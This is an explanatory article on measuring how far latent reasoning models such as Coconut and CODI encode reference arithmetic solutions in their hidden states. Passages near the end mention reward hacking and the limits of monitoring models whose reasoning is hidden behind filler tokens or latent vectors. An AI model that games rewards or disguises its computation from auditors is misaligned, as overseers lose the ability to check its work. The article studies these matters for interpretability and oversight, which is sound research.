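# Measuring how much of a reference solution a model's hidden states encode

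## Hidden states, reference solutions and reading numbers out of a model

Language models can answer questions that take several steps of arithmetic without writing down the steps. To find out how much of the working such a model does internally, researchers take a known correct solution, look for its numbers in the model's internal activations, and count how often they find them. This is part of interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute to produce an output.

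In a typical problem, Carmen needs 10 minutes for a crossword puzzle and 5 minutes for a sudoku. Over the weekend she solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. How much time does she spend? Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, gave this problem to a small model that answers without written working, and it correctly answered 70.

A person would get to 70 by adding 30 minutes of crosswords and 40 minutes of sudokus. The answer alone doesn't show whether the model did the same. It may have computed 30 and 40 and added them, taken another valid route, or made a lucky guess at a typical answer for such problems. When a model writes out a chain of thought (reasoning steps before the answer), a reader can look for the 30 and the 40 in the text, although written steps don't always reflect the computation faithfully. Without that text, the reader has to look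 inside the model.

### Tokens, layers and positions

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary and can be words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or short numbers such as 30. At each position in the sequence, the model starts with the token's embedding, a vector that represents the token, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer mixes in information from earlier positions and outputs a revised vector. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state.

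The model that solved Carmen's problem is built on GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and represents each hidden state as a list of 768 numbers. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (Deng, Prasad and colleagues, 2023) arranges the hidden states from a run over T tokens through L layers in an L × T grid. The model uses only the top-layer state at the last position to choose the next token. The other states hold intermediate results, so if the network did compute a 30 on its way to 70, we would look for it among these states.

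### Reading a hidden state

The cheapest way to read a hidden state borrows machinery that the model already has. To produce a word, a model normalises its last hidden state and multiplies it by an output matrix W, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. Vocabulary projection, also known as the logit lens, applies the same operation to whatever hidden state h a researcher is curious about:

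s = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the model's final normalisation layer, which rescales the vector, and s holds one score per token, the dot product of that token's row with the normalised state. The top-k are the k tokens with the highest scores. A softmax would turn the scores into probabilities without changing their order.

The model that solved Carmen's problem processes seven positions between the question and the answer. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe projected the last-layer state at each position, the top-ranked token was 30 at the second, 40 at the fifth and 70 at the seventh. At the first position, 3 and 10 ranked second and third, as did 5 and 8 at the fourth. The lists also contained clutter, such as "whereas" and "plus" at the third position.

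How much such a list reveals depends on k. Dilgren and Wiegreffe set k to ten, out of the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. In three of the four models they studied, the top ten tokens hold at least 90% of the probability on the median problem. In the fourth, the top 5,000 are needed to reach that share. A larger k captures more of what the state encodes, but also more numbers that appear by chance.

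The method can be applied to any layer. *Decoding intermediate activations in llama-2-7b*, a write-up from the summer of 2023, applies it to successive layers of a 7-billion-parameter model given the phrase "The capital of Germany is". Words for "city" appear by layer 11, "Berlin" emerges around layer 19, and its probability climbs from under 1% to 96% between layers 20 and 24. Reading lower layers this way is riskier, though. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the plain projection fails to give plausible predictions for some model families, and that a model may represent the same feature differently from one layer to the next. Dilgren and Wiegreffe use the final layer, where the model performs the same operation to generate text.

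A probe is a small classifier or regressor trained to predict a chosen value from hidden states. A researcher would collect states from thousands of problems like Carmen's, label each with the time spent on crosswords, and train the probe to predict the label. A probe can detect information that corresponds to no token in the vocabulary. Its success shows that the state contains enough information to compute the value, but doesn't quite prove that the model had computed it, since a powerful probe may do some of the arithmetic itself.

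Activation patching tests whether the model uses what a hidden state holds, which neither a projection nor a probe can show. An experimenter runs the model on Carmen's problem, then on a version with 5 crosswords, where the first product is 50. The experimenter then copies the hidden state that seems to carry the product from the second run into the first and lets the first run finish. If the answer changes from 70 to 90, the model was using the number stored in that state.

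### A solution as a graph

All this presupposes a list of numbers to look for. The list comes from a reference solution, a known correct solution written as steps (papers also call it a gold reasoning trace). Carmen's has three: 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, and 30 + 40 = 70. Each step combines operands into a result. If an arrow runs from every operand to the result it feeds, the solution becomes a graph:

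```
10 ──┐
     ├──> 30 ──┐
 3 ──┘         │
               ├──> 70
 5 ──┐         │
     ├──> 40 ──┘
 8 ──┘
```

The four numbers on the left are operands from the question. The 30 and the 40 are intermediate results, values that one step produces and a later step uses, so each is a single node with arrows both in and out. They matter most when searching the hidden states because the question does not contain them, so the model has to compute them, whereas a 10 in a hidden state may just be a copy of the text.

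The written solution computes the crosswords before the sudokus, but no arrow in the graph connects the two products, so a model could compute them in either order or at the same time. The graph also leaves out the operators. Dilgren and Wiegreffe rarely saw a multiplication or addition sign in the projections of the models they studied, so they search only for numbers.

A problem can have several correct graphs. In one question from the literature, 30% of 600 employees get a promotion and 10% get a bonus, and the task is to find how many get neither. The reference solution computes 180 and 60, adds them to get 240, and subtracts that from 600 to get 360. Someone else might add the percentages first, see that 60% of the employees remain, and take 60% of 600. This solution is equally correct but never computes 180 or 240.

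### Coconut and CODI

Carmen's 70 came from a latent reasoning model, which is trained to feed its hidden states back into itself as reasoning steps instead of words. This model uses Coconut (Chain of Continuous Thought), a method that Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues developed at Meta and described in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024).

An ordinary model picks a token, looks up its embedding and takes that embedding as the next input. Coconut skips both operations. After the question comes a marker that opens the latent stretch, and from there on the last-layer hidden state at each position goes straight in as the input at the next one. These recycled vectors are the latent tokens. After a fixed number of them, six in the arithmetic models discussed here, a closing marker switches the model back to text and it writes its answer. (The opening marker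 and the six latent tokens each leave a last-layer state behind, hence the seven positions in Carmen's problem.)

A pretrained model does not take to this naturally. Deng, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition*, compared last-layer hidden states with token embeddings and found that the two occupy clearly separate regions, so a latent token is a kind of input that the lower layers never met in pretraining. Hao and colleagues get the model used to it in stages. It first learns to write complete solutions. At stage k, the training data lose their first k written steps, and k × c latent tokens take the place of those steps, with c = 2 for arithmetic on GPT-2. For Carmen's problem the stages would run like this:

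| Stage | Latent tokens | What the model still writes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 1 | 2 | 5 × 8 = 40, 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 2 | 4 | 30 + 40 = 70, answer |
| 3 | 6 | answer |

A further stage keeps the six latent tokens and deletes any steps that remain in longer solutions. At every stage, the training loss covers only the remaining text, so no term rewards the first two latent tokens for storing 30. But at stages 1 and 2 the model still has to write "30 + 40", which is much easier if those tokens store 30.

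Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, keep the feedback loop, add a small two-layer network between each hidden state and the next input, and do away with the stages. One model learns two tasks side by side. In the written mode it sees the question and produces the steps and the answer. In the latent mode it runs through six latent tokens and produces the answer alone. A third term in the loss ties the modes together:

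L = α · L_written + β · L_latent + γ · L_align

L_align compares the two modes at a single position, the colon in "The answer is:", just before the answer. It takes the absolute difference between the two hidden states at every layer and averages over the layers. Training shrinks this difference by adjusting only the latent mode, with the written mode as a fixed target.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of CODI's training solutions, which affects what a search of the hidden states can find. If the step were included, the written mode could copy the answer from the line above, and its hidden state at the colon would have little reasoning to pass on. Including it cuts GPT-2's accuracy from 43.7% to 31.7%. So for a problem like Carmen's, CODI trains on the 30 and the 40 but never on "30 + 40 = 70". One of the paper's worked examples is consistent with this. Walt walks 4 miles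 on Monday and 6 times as many on Tuesday, and his total through Wednesday is 41. CODI's latent positions project to 24 and then 28, with punctuation marks in between, and the answer, 13, is in none of the top-five lists until the model writes it. In Carmen's case, the Coconut model, which had also trained on final steps, already had 70 as its top token at the last latent position.

Coconut and CODI both learn from worked solutions, and both do poorly without them. Coconut on GPT-2 solves 34.1% of the test problems, against 42.9% for a model that writes its steps and 16.5% for one trained only to answer directly. When Hao and colleagues skipped the stages and trained on questions and answers with the latent tokens present from the start, accuracy was 14.4%, so the latent tokens alone gave no improvement over answering directly. CODI without the alignment term falls to 24.5%. Finding a reference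 solution inside such a model is therefore less surprising than finding one inside a model that had never seen solutions of that form.

An older experiment gives some reason to take this seriously. The 2023 system by Deng and colleagues learned to predict, layer by layer, the hidden states of another model that was writing out its steps. At each layer it also chose a word label, which training tied to the words of the written solution. After that phase, the labels often spelled out recognisable equations. The researchers then trained the whole system further on final answers alone, so nothing in the training rewarded legible steps any more. Accuracy on the validation problems rose from 11.2% to 21.9%, and the labels turned into strings of unrelated words.

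These are small models. GPT-2 Small has 124 million parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the other base model in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study, has about a billion. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) extends both methods to a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Hao and colleagues tried Coconut on an 8-billion-parameter Llama, which scored 43.6%, barely above the 42.2% it scored with direct answers.

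### GSM8k-Aug

The worked solutions come from GSM8k-Aug, a dataset derived from GSM8K. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI introduced GSM8K in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021). It contains 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people, each taking between 2 and 8 steps of addition, subtraction, multiplication or division. That was too few to train a model to reason silently, so Deng and colleagues (2023) prompted GPT-4 about 80,000 times, each time giving it five random GSM8K examples and asking for new ones in the same format. They discarded any problem whose last equation did not match its stated answer, which left about 379,000. For the model that was to supply the hidden states, they also removed the prose from the solutions and kept only the equations.

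The version in use today has about 385,000 training problems and uses the original 1,319 GSM8K test questions as its test set. Each reference solution has 1 to 8 steps, and each step is an equation. The dataset remains a standard choice. *Structural Process Supervision for Latent Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (September 2026) and *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching* (October 2026) both use it.

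The dataset suits this kind of search because every step is a bare equation with a definite numerical result. Dilgren and Wiegreffe drop 125 of the 1,319 test problems because the last step of the reference solution does not produce the correct answer, which leaves 1,194. Nearly every question comes with only one written solution, so they add solutions from a companion set, MultiChain GSM8k-Aug, to allow for other routes. Each problem then has between 1 and 10 references, with a median of 5. However, the added solutions keep the original number of steps, so they would not include the shorter route through the employee problem.

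Some solutions also use the same number for two different quantities. In one problem, John's grass grows half an inch a month, and he cuts it to 2 inches whenever it reaches 4. Each cut costs $100, and the problem asks for the yearly cost. The reference solution is 4 − 2 = 2, 2 / 0.5 = 4, 12 / 4 = 3, 100 × 3 = 300. A 4 in a hidden state could be the height of the grass or the number of months between cuts. The 12, the number of months in a year, does not appear in the question.

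### What a count can report

Suppose a search through the projections for Carmen's problem finds 30 and 70 but not 40. Counting single values gives a hit for 30 and a miss for 40. Counting steps gives two out of three if every step whose result appears gets credit. Counting whole solutions gives zero. All three are fair descriptions of the same hidden states, and papers report all three kinds of count in similar language.

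The share of values a model encodes can be much larger than the share of solutions it encodes in full. Suppose a search needs six numbers, the four operands from the question and the two intermediate results, and each shows up in 90% of problems. If the misses are independent, all six show up together in 0.9⁶, or 53%, of problems. The figure is 40% if no two misses fall on the same problem, and 90% if all six numbers are missed on the same problems. So "the model encodes 90% of the values" and "the model encodes about half of the solutions" may describe the same result. For the same model, a search that needs only the two intermediate results would find both in 81% of problems if the misses are independent.

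Hao and colleagues decoded one latent token in one word problem and found intermediate values there, which is weak evidence that hidden states encode single values. Dilgren and Wiegreffe count whole solutions, using a search that works backward from the final answer and succeeds only if it finds every step. Shen and colleagues report that, among problems CODI answered correctly, its top-five intermediate results match the reference 97.1% of the time for one step, 83.9% for two and 75.0% for three. They do not make clear whether a problem with some results missing earns partial credit or none, so it is uncertain whether these figures measure single values or whole solutions.

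CODI's intermediate results get harder to read off as solutions grow longer, even when the final answer is right. The decline in the rate supports this whether or not the scoring gives partial credit. With partial credit, the rate should have stayed near 97% if values in longer solutions were as easy to find as those in short ones. Without partial credit, independent misses at the one-step rate would have lowered it only to about 94% and 92%.

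## How a search for a complete solution works and what it found

Shen and colleagues give CODI's top-five match rates (97.1%, 83.9% and 75.0%) by number of steps, but they don't seem to count the final step. Walt's walking problem is labelled "two steps", although its solution has three (4 × 6 = 24, 4 + 24 = 28, 41 − 28 = 13). So the 75.0% is for solutions with three intermediate results, one more than Carmen's problem has.

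These rates cover only results. For operands, Shen and colleagues looked at attention, the mechanism by which one position draws information from earlier ones, and listed the ten or so tokens that each latent position attended to most. In Walt's problem, the list for the position that projects to 24 includes 4 and 6. The list for the position that projects to 28 includes 4 and the earlier position that holds 24. These lists are consistent with the model fetching two operands and combining them, but they don't show which numbers went into each result, because both lists include all three numbers in the question, even 41, which neither step uses. Shen and colleagues show such lists for a few problems and give no percentages for operands.

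They also tested whether the decoded numbers account for everything CODI gains from its latent tokens. They trained an ordinary GPT-2 to write just the intermediate results before its answer, in the form "20, 7, 27". It solved 34.0% of the test problems, or 35.7% when it also wrote the operators, compared with 43.7% for CODI. They conclude that CODI learns more than just the intermediate results from its written mode. That may be right, but the models were also trained differently, which could explain some of the gap.

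### The backtracking search

Dilgren and Wiegreffe set a stricter test. Their backtracking search succeeds only if every number in a solution appears in the projections, operands included, and in an order in which the model could have used them. Its inputs are a reference solution, the top-ten lists at the seven latent positions, and the top-ten list at the position where the model produces its answer. It proceeds as follows:

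1. Build the solution's graph, with the final answer as its root. The numbers with no step behind them are its leaves.
2. Check the answer position. If the reference answer is not in the top ten there, the search fails at once. (When the model has answered correctly, the answer is the top token, so this check always passes.)
3. Start a list of wanted numbers with the operands of the last step.
4. Go to the last latent position and look for a wanted number in its top ten. If there is one, record the position, cross the number off, and add its own operands to the list.
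5. Move back one position and repeat, down to the first.
6. Report success if every leaf has found a place.

The order rule comes from step 4. The search adds an operand to the wanted list only after it has placed the result that operand feeds. From then on it only moves backward, so any place it finds for the operand must be at an earlier position. This also means a leaf can't have a place unless everything between it and the answer has one, so checking the leaves at the end is enough.

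A number in the solution may appear at several positions, and taking the first match can leave no positions for the operands. The search therefore keeps several partial assignments and drops those that cannot be completed. If more than one is completed, it picks the one with the highest-ranked tokens and the earliest positions. It then repeats the process for every other reference solution to the problem, and a success on any of them can count.

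The search ignores operators, which seldom appear in the projections and can be ambiguous when they do. In one CODI example, the list between two results contains a slash, an asterisk and an equals sign all at once. Leaving them out costs less than one might expect, since the operands and the result usually settle the operator. If 5 and 8 lead to 40, the step was a multiplication. (2 and 2 leading to 4 could be either.)

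The search also accepts a partial match for numbers that the tokeniser splits into pieces. A projection can only show single tokens, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe count the first non-zero piece as the whole number. In the problem about John's grass, finding a 5 would count as finding 0.5.

### Carmen's problem

These are the numbers from Carmen's solution that appear in the Coconut model's top-ten lists, with their ranks:

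| Position | Numbers from the solution (rank) | Some of the other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (2), 10 (3), 30 (10) | 15, "third" |
| 2 | 30 (1), 3 (5) | 20, 33, 300 |
| 3 | none | 75, "whereas", "plus" |
| 4 | 5 (2), 8 (3) | 80, 7, 25 |
| 5 | 40 (1) | 44, 35, 50 |
| 6 | 30 (2) | 302, 80 |
| 7 | 70 (1) | 74, 90, 82 |

The top token at the answer position is 70, so the search can begin looking for 30 and 40. Position 7 has neither. It does have 70, but the search ignores it because it looks for the answer only at the answer position. Position 6 has a 30, and the search keeps open both the option of using it and the option of finding a 30 at an earlier position. Position 5 has the only 40 in the table, so the search adds 5 and 8 to the values it is looking for and finds both at position 4.

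In the remaining branch, 30 needs a 10 and a 3 before it. The only 10 is at position 1. The candidate positions for 30 are 1, 2 and 6. Position 1, where 30 ranks tenth, is ruled out because nothing comes before it. Positions 2 and 6 both work, but the preference for high ranks and early positions favours position 2. The final reading is 10 and 3 at position 1, 30 at position 2, 5 and 8 at position 4, and 40 at position 5. This happens to follow the order of the written solution.

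In this reading, two pairs of numbers share a position. The published pseudocode places only one number per position in any one assignment. Taken literally, it would reject Carmen's problem, because 5 and 8 both appear only at position 4. Dilgren and Wiegreffe present the problem as a success, so the code behind their counts is presumably more flexible than the pseudocode.

Ten tokens can also represent fewer than ten numbers. At position 2, the list has only six different numbers, because some tokens are duplicates and others are not numbers. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "30" and "30" with a space in front, and these take the first two places. The number 33 appears twice as well.

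### What each setting demands

Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on 1,194 arithmetic test problems and four models, the Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They left out two datasets of logic puzzles because the models nearly always gave the same answers to those puzzles without any latent tokens, so there was little reason to look for a solution in those tokens. Coconut answered 401 of the arithmetic problems correctly on GPT-2 and 435 on Llama, while CODI answered 519 on GPT-2 and 683 on Llama.

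The search varied in two ways. It used either the original reference solution alone or also the alternatives from MultiChain GSM8k-Aug. It also either required every operand to appear in the projections or accepted numbers from the question without this check.

The second choice matters a great deal. Suppose a solution has n steps, each with two operands, and uses every number once. Its graph then has n + 1 leaves and n − 1 intermediate results, besides the answer. A search that has to find everything needs

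(n + 1) + (n − 1) = 2n

numbers in the projections. If the numbers in the question come free, it needs only the n − 1 intermediate results. For Carmen's problem that is six numbers in the strict setting and two in the lenient one.

There is a good case for the lenient setting. The question stays in the model's input and every latent position can attend to it, so a model can use the 10 and the 3 without first copying them into a latent token. But the lenient search doesn't check which numbers from the question went into a result. It finds 30 and 40 before 70 and assumes the model used the right numbers from the question.

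The search must still find any number that is neither in the question nor the result of a step, such as the 100 used to turn a percentage into a fraction or the 12 months in a year. This probably explains why the search fails on some correct answers with one-step solutions. These solutions have no intermediate results, so the search should succeed on all of them when question numbers are allowed. It succeeds on 9 out of 10 for Coconut on GPT-2, and on only 9 out of 13 for CODI.

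### Counts for correct answers

For the two GPT-2 models, the search found a complete solution in the following shares of correctly answered problems:

| Model | Original solution only | Any known solution | Original, question numbers allowed | Any, question numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 54% | 65% | 85% | 93% |
| CODI | 5% | 8% | 61% | 71% |

With Coconut, adding question numbers raises the count more than adding alternative solutions, whichever is added first. Alternative solutions raise it from 54% to 65%, and question numbers then raise it to 93%. Question numbers alone raise it from 54% to 85%.

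For CODI, the numbers given in the problem account for nearly all the difference between the strict and lenient searches. In one problem, Terry eats 2 yogurts a day, 4 yogurts cost $5, and the question is how much he spends in 30 days. The reference solution is 2 × 30 = 60, 60 ÷ 4 = 15, 5 × 15 = 75. CODI's first latent position projects to 60, and the third, fifth and seventh project to 15, with symbols such as slashes and angle brackets in between. The strict search fails because 2, 30, 4 and 5 don't appear in any of the lists. The lenient search succeeds because it needs only 60 and 15.

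Both Llama models behave much more like CODI on GPT-2 than like Coconut on GPT-2. For the Llama models and CODI on GPT-2, the search finds a known solution in 65% to 71% of correct answers when it can use numbers from the question, and in 8% to 17% when it has to find every number. Only Coconut on GPT-2 reaches 65% on the stricter search. The other three models generally store results without the operands.

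It is unclear why Coconut on GPT-2 is different. The Coconut method alone can't explain it, because Coconut on Llama doesn't show the same pattern. The training schedule may be the reason, since the GPT-2 version received two latent tokens for every written step that training removed, and the Llama version received one. The second token leaves a spare position for the operands before each result, and the model seems to use it this way in Carmen's problem (10 and 3, then 30; later 5 and 8, then 40). But the two versions also differ in size and other training settings, and nobody has varied only the number of tokens per step to see whether the operands disappear.

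Some solutions might match by accident, since the search covers seven lists of ten tokens, many of them numbers. To estimate how often this happens, Dilgren and Wiegreffe ran the search on five random solutions from other problems with the same number of steps. Five is also the median number of known solutions per problem, so the random solutions get about as many attempts as the real ones. On correct answers, at least one of the five matched 7% of the time for Coconut on GPT-2 and 2% for CODI on GPT-2, even with question numbers allowed. A single random solution matched about 1% of the time. Across all four models and both right and wrong answers, the rate of at least one match in five ranged from 2% to 8%, far below the rates for real solutions. However, a random solution usually ends in a different answer, so it is unlikely to pass even the first check.

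### Longer solutions

The counts fall as solutions get longer, and so does the number of problems they are based on. Any known solution is accepted in this table, and each cell gives the rate without question numbers, then the rate with them.

| Steps | Numbers to find | Coconut on GPT-2 | CODI on GPT-2 | Correct answers (Coconut, CODI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 / 0 | 90% / 90% | 23% / 69% | 10, 13 |
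| 2 | 4 / 1 | 68% / 99% | 12% / 85% | 187, 222 |
| 3 | 6 / 2 | 70% / 95% | 5% / 73% | 143, 172 |
| 4 | 8 / 3 | 49% / 79% | 3% / 50% | 47, 88 |
| 5 | 10 / 4 | 23% / 38% | 5% / 20% | 13, 20 |

When numbers from the question are allowed, the search's success rate for Coconut falls from 99% on two-step solutions to 38% on five-step ones, and for CODI from 85% to 20%. Dilgren and Wiegreffe read this as a limit on how long a chain of steps the models can maintain. However, a longer solution has more intermediate results to find, so the rate would fall somewhat even if each result were as easy to find as in a short solution.

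A rough calculation separates the two effects. At two steps the search needs one intermediate result, and for CODI it succeeds 85% of the time. If every further result were just as easy to find and the misses were independent, the rates for three, four and five steps would be 0.85², 0.85³ and 0.85⁴, or 72%, 61% and 52%. The observed rates are 73%, 50% and 20%, so CODI matches the prediction at three steps but falls below it at four and five. For Coconut the same calculation predicts 98%, 97% and 96%, against 95%, 79% and 38% observed. In both models, success therefore declines more than the number of results needed would explain, mainly from four steps on.

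Its size at five steps is much less certain. Coconut's 38% is 5 problems out of 13, with a 95% interval of about 18% to 64%, and CODI's 20% is 4 out of 20, with an interval of about 8% to 42%. The four-step figures are better evidence because they come from 47 and 88 problems.

Differences in problem length explain little of why the search finds a known solution for a smaller share of CODI's correct answers than of Coconut's. CODI does answer more long problems correctly, 108 against 60 at four and five steps, but if its correct answers had the same mix of lengths as Coconut's, its 71% would rise only to about 74%. The search finds a known solution in roughly 370 problems for each model. CODI has another 150 correct answers for which the search finds none, against about 30 for Coconut. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute such failures mostly to the limits of the search and treat their counts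 as lower bounds.

The length figures also allow a comparison with the earlier check, once the solutions are lined up by their number of intermediate results:

| Intermediate results | Shen and colleagues, top five | Dilgren and Wiegreffe, top ten, question numbers allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.1% | 85% |
| 2 | 83.9% | 73% |
| 3 | 75.0% | 50% |

If anything, the second column should be higher, because it uses longer lists and accepts alternative solutions, and the model is a CODI checkpoint that Shen and colleagues released themselves. Partial credit can't explain the difference in the first row, where there is only one result to find. A likelier cause is that only the backtracking search has to locate numbers from outside the question. The 25-point gap in the last row is wider and would make sense if the earlier check gave credit for each result separately, so the 75.0% may not be a share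 of complete solutions.

### Counts for wrong answers

A model that gets a problem wrong may still have part or all of the right solution in its hidden states. For wrong answers, Dilgren and Wiegreffe start the search from the correct answer, provided it is in the top ten at the answer position. When numbers from the question are allowed, the search finds a known solution in 24% to 36% of wrong answers, depending on the model. For Coconut on GPT-2, it finds one in 36% of wrong answers and 93% of correct answers. For CODI on GPT-2, the rates are 24% and 71%.

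Dilgren and Wiegreffe treat this contrast as their main evidence that the models calculate intermediate steps and combine them into an answer, much as a model does when it writes out its steps. If the reference solution were found in the hidden states as often for wrong answers as for right ones, it would be hard to argue that it contributed to the right ones.

But much of the contrast comes from the check at the answer position. Correct answers always pass it, while only 369 of 793 wrong answers (46.5%) pass for Coconut on GPT-2 and 337 of 675 (49.9%) for CODI on GPT-2. The search fails on the rest before looking at any latent tokens. If the published percentages are shares of all wrong answers, as the wording suggests, the search succeeds on about 77% of the wrong answers that pass for Coconut and about 48% for CODI. Among answers that pass, the difference between right and wrong would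 then shrink from 57 points to 16 for Coconut and from 47 to 23 for CODI. Problem length may explain part of the remaining difference, since the models presumably make more mistakes on longer problems, where the search finds less anyway.

One of these wrong answers shows how a model can encode a complete solution and still make a mistake. Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much she had at the start. The reference solution is 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. Coconut on GPT-2 has 5 and 8 at the first latent position, 40 as the top token at the second, and 100 at the fourth. It then answers 140, adding 40 to 100 instead of subtracting it. The correct answer, 60, ranks sixth at the answer position, which is high enough for the search to start. Since the other numbers in the solution are also present, the problem counts as one where the model encodes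 the full reference solution.

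## Three views of what the counts show

The model got Bailey's problem wrong even though its hidden states encoded the correct solution. It may have worked out that solution and then taken a different last step. Perhaps hidden states can encode numbers that don't affect the answer. Or the model may have encoded two solutions at once. Researchers disagree in similar ways about what the counts show overall.

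### The model follows the expected solution in compressed form

Dilgren and Wiegreffe conclude that latent reasoning models probably solve elementary maths problems much as models with a written chain of thought do. They find it plausible that training on worked solutions compresses those solutions instead of replacing them with a less understandable method. That would explain why the search finds known solutions far more often when the model answers correctly than when it answers wrongly.

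They also treat the counts as lower bounds. The failures they examined on correct answers looked more ordinary than the worst case, in which the model reaches the answer in a way nobody can interpret. In one problem, three people have 36, 40 and 46 crabs, and the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76 before adding 46. The model seems to add all three numbers at once. The search fails because 76 never appears, even though the model's method is correct and easy to follow. In other cases, the model seems to represent a percentage differently from the reference, or one result is missing from an otherwise complete solution. A better search would presumably recover some of these.

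Dilgren and Wiegreffe's second procedure, forward chaining, avoids a natural objection to the backtracking search, which is that the search is given the solution in advance. Forward chaining builds a candidate solution from the projections alone, then edits numbers in the question and checks whether the projected result of each step changes as it should. For Coconut on GPT-2, it finds a solution that passes this test for 67% to 93% of correct answers, depending on how many edits each step has to pass.

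Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that solutions decoded from hidden states would be useful even without proof that the model relies on them. Written chains of thought don't always reflect a model's computation either, but they have helped researchers catch reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward without doing the intended task. A decoded solution could be a similar warning sign. Failing to find one may also be informative, since both procedures succeed less often when the model's answer is wrong.

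Standard tools have given similar results on CODI in work that doesn't use these counts. In a version built on Llama-3.2-1B, the third and fifth latent tokens hold the two intermediate results of three-step problems, and overwriting the second result sometimes changes the answer to match the new value. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) similarly compares latent tokens with written reasoning, then alters the tokens to see whether the output changes predictably.

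Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging result may be an artifact of training on worked solutions. Vocabulary projection might fail on a model that learned latent reasoning during pretraining, with less influence from written steps. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) offers some evidence against that worry. The researchers studied DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, two large general-purpose models that answer some questions better when filler tokens, such as a row of dots, separate the question from the answer. Nobody trained these models to compute over dots, yet the hidden states at the dots contain intermediate values that the researchers could usually recover without knowing them in advance.

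People who monitor AI systems by reading their written reasoning learn nothing from a row of dots. Brauer and colleagues reply that an auditor with access to the hidden states can still learn a good deal: "Opaque is not necessarily the same as unauditable." They limit this claim to tasks that break cleanly into steps with nameable results, and to models with no incentive to disguise their computation. The claim is about access to information, so it could hold even if the models don't follow a textbook solution.

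### Finding a number does not show that the model used it

Coconut's training gives a reason to doubt that the model uses every value it stores. Storing a 30 helps while the model still has to write "30 + 40". The model could keep storing it in the last stage, when it writes only the answer and may reach 70 another way, perhaps straight from the question. Finding the 30 would still count as a success, even if the model didn't use it.

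In their revised paper, Dilgren and Wiegreffe accept that finding a solution in the hidden states doesn't prove the model uses it. They call their evidence "correlational rather than causal" and express the same reservation about forward chaining. Editing the question shows that the projected number depends on the question, but it doesn't show that the model uses that number to reach its answer.

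Jin, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Final Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, ask whether latent steps drive the final answer, which they call faithfulness. A model that follows the required reasoning should change its answer when an edit to the question changes the result of that reasoning. Passing this test is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, since a model could also respond to the edit through a shortcut. Accuracy can't replace the test, because the two can move in opposite directions. During one stretch of Coconut's training on logic puzzles, accuracy rose from 73% to 91%, while the share of correct answers that changed as they should after such an edit fell from 70% to 28%.

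It is less clear how far this applies to the counts, because they come from arithmetic. Jin and colleagues found that Coconut's answers to GSM8K problems became less sensitive to the latent tokens during training when it was trained to choose between two answers, but more sensitive when it was trained to produce the number itself, as in Dilgren and Wiegreffe's study. So the latent tokens probably do matter in the setting where the counts were highest, but the answers may depend on the 30 and the 40 or on something else the tokens carry.

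A separate objection is that the measurement method itself may produce the counts. This concern is clearest with activation verbalizers, models trained to describe a hidden state in ordinary language. *Can activation verbalizers surface an internal chain of thought?* reports descriptions that mention sensible methods and intermediate values, but notes that confabulation is hard to rule out. A verbalizer that can recover roughly what the problem was and guess the model's output can make up the steps in between. In *current activation oracles are hard to use*, a related tool, which answers questions about hidden states, invented numbers regardless of the arithmetic problem.

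The verbalizer evaluation adds that a plausible chain of reasoning is probably easier to invent for a correct output than for a wrong one. A verbalizer could therefore seem to find more reasoning behind correct answers even if it invented all of that reasoning. This concern is relevant to Dilgren and Wiegreffe's main evidence, which is also a contrast between correct and wrong answers.

Vocabulary projection only ranks tokens, so it can't produce a false account of the model's reasoning in this way. The backtracking search starts with a ready-made account, the reference solution, written by someone who had the problem and worked toward the right answer. The search then looks for numbers that fit that solution. The random solutions offer more protection the more closely they resemble a wrong solution that someone might mistake for the model's own.

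*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) shows that patterns earlier work attributed to feeding hidden states back into the model also appear in models that went through the same training stages without the feedback, and even in untrained models. Such a pattern therefore can't by itself show what the feedback contributes. The paper recommends first finding the parts of the hidden states that influence the answer, then interpreting those.

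### The reference solution is the wrong template

In both views so far, the reference solution is what we look for. Hao and colleagues suggested a different use for latent tokens. A model that writes out its reasoning has to commit to one option at every step. Suppose a logic puzzle lists four categories for Alex, and only one leads to the answer. The model has to name one, and if it picks badly, it may reach a dead end and invent a link that isn't in the puzzle.

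A latent token could hold all four options with different weights, and the next could hold what follows from each. This would resemble breadth-first search, which explores every option one step away before any option two steps away. Hao and colleagues argue that delaying the choice helps because options far from the goal are harder to judge than options near it. They add that Coconut's training doesn't require a latent token to reproduce the step it replaces, so the model can learn a better way to represent its reasoning than human language.

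If a model reasons like this, results from counting one solution at a time are hard to interpret. A success would show that the reference was among the candidates, as it was for Bailey, but not that the model had chosen it. A failure could mean that the model had already dropped the reference in favour of another valid route.

Some researchers doubt that Coconut searches in this way. Dilgren and Wiegreffe argue that the leading candidate in Hao and colleagues' puzzles is usually the model's final answer, which it could have given without latent tokens. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) tests parallel search as a hypothesis on a modified Coconut, because the original tended to go straight to the answer with fewer latent tokens.

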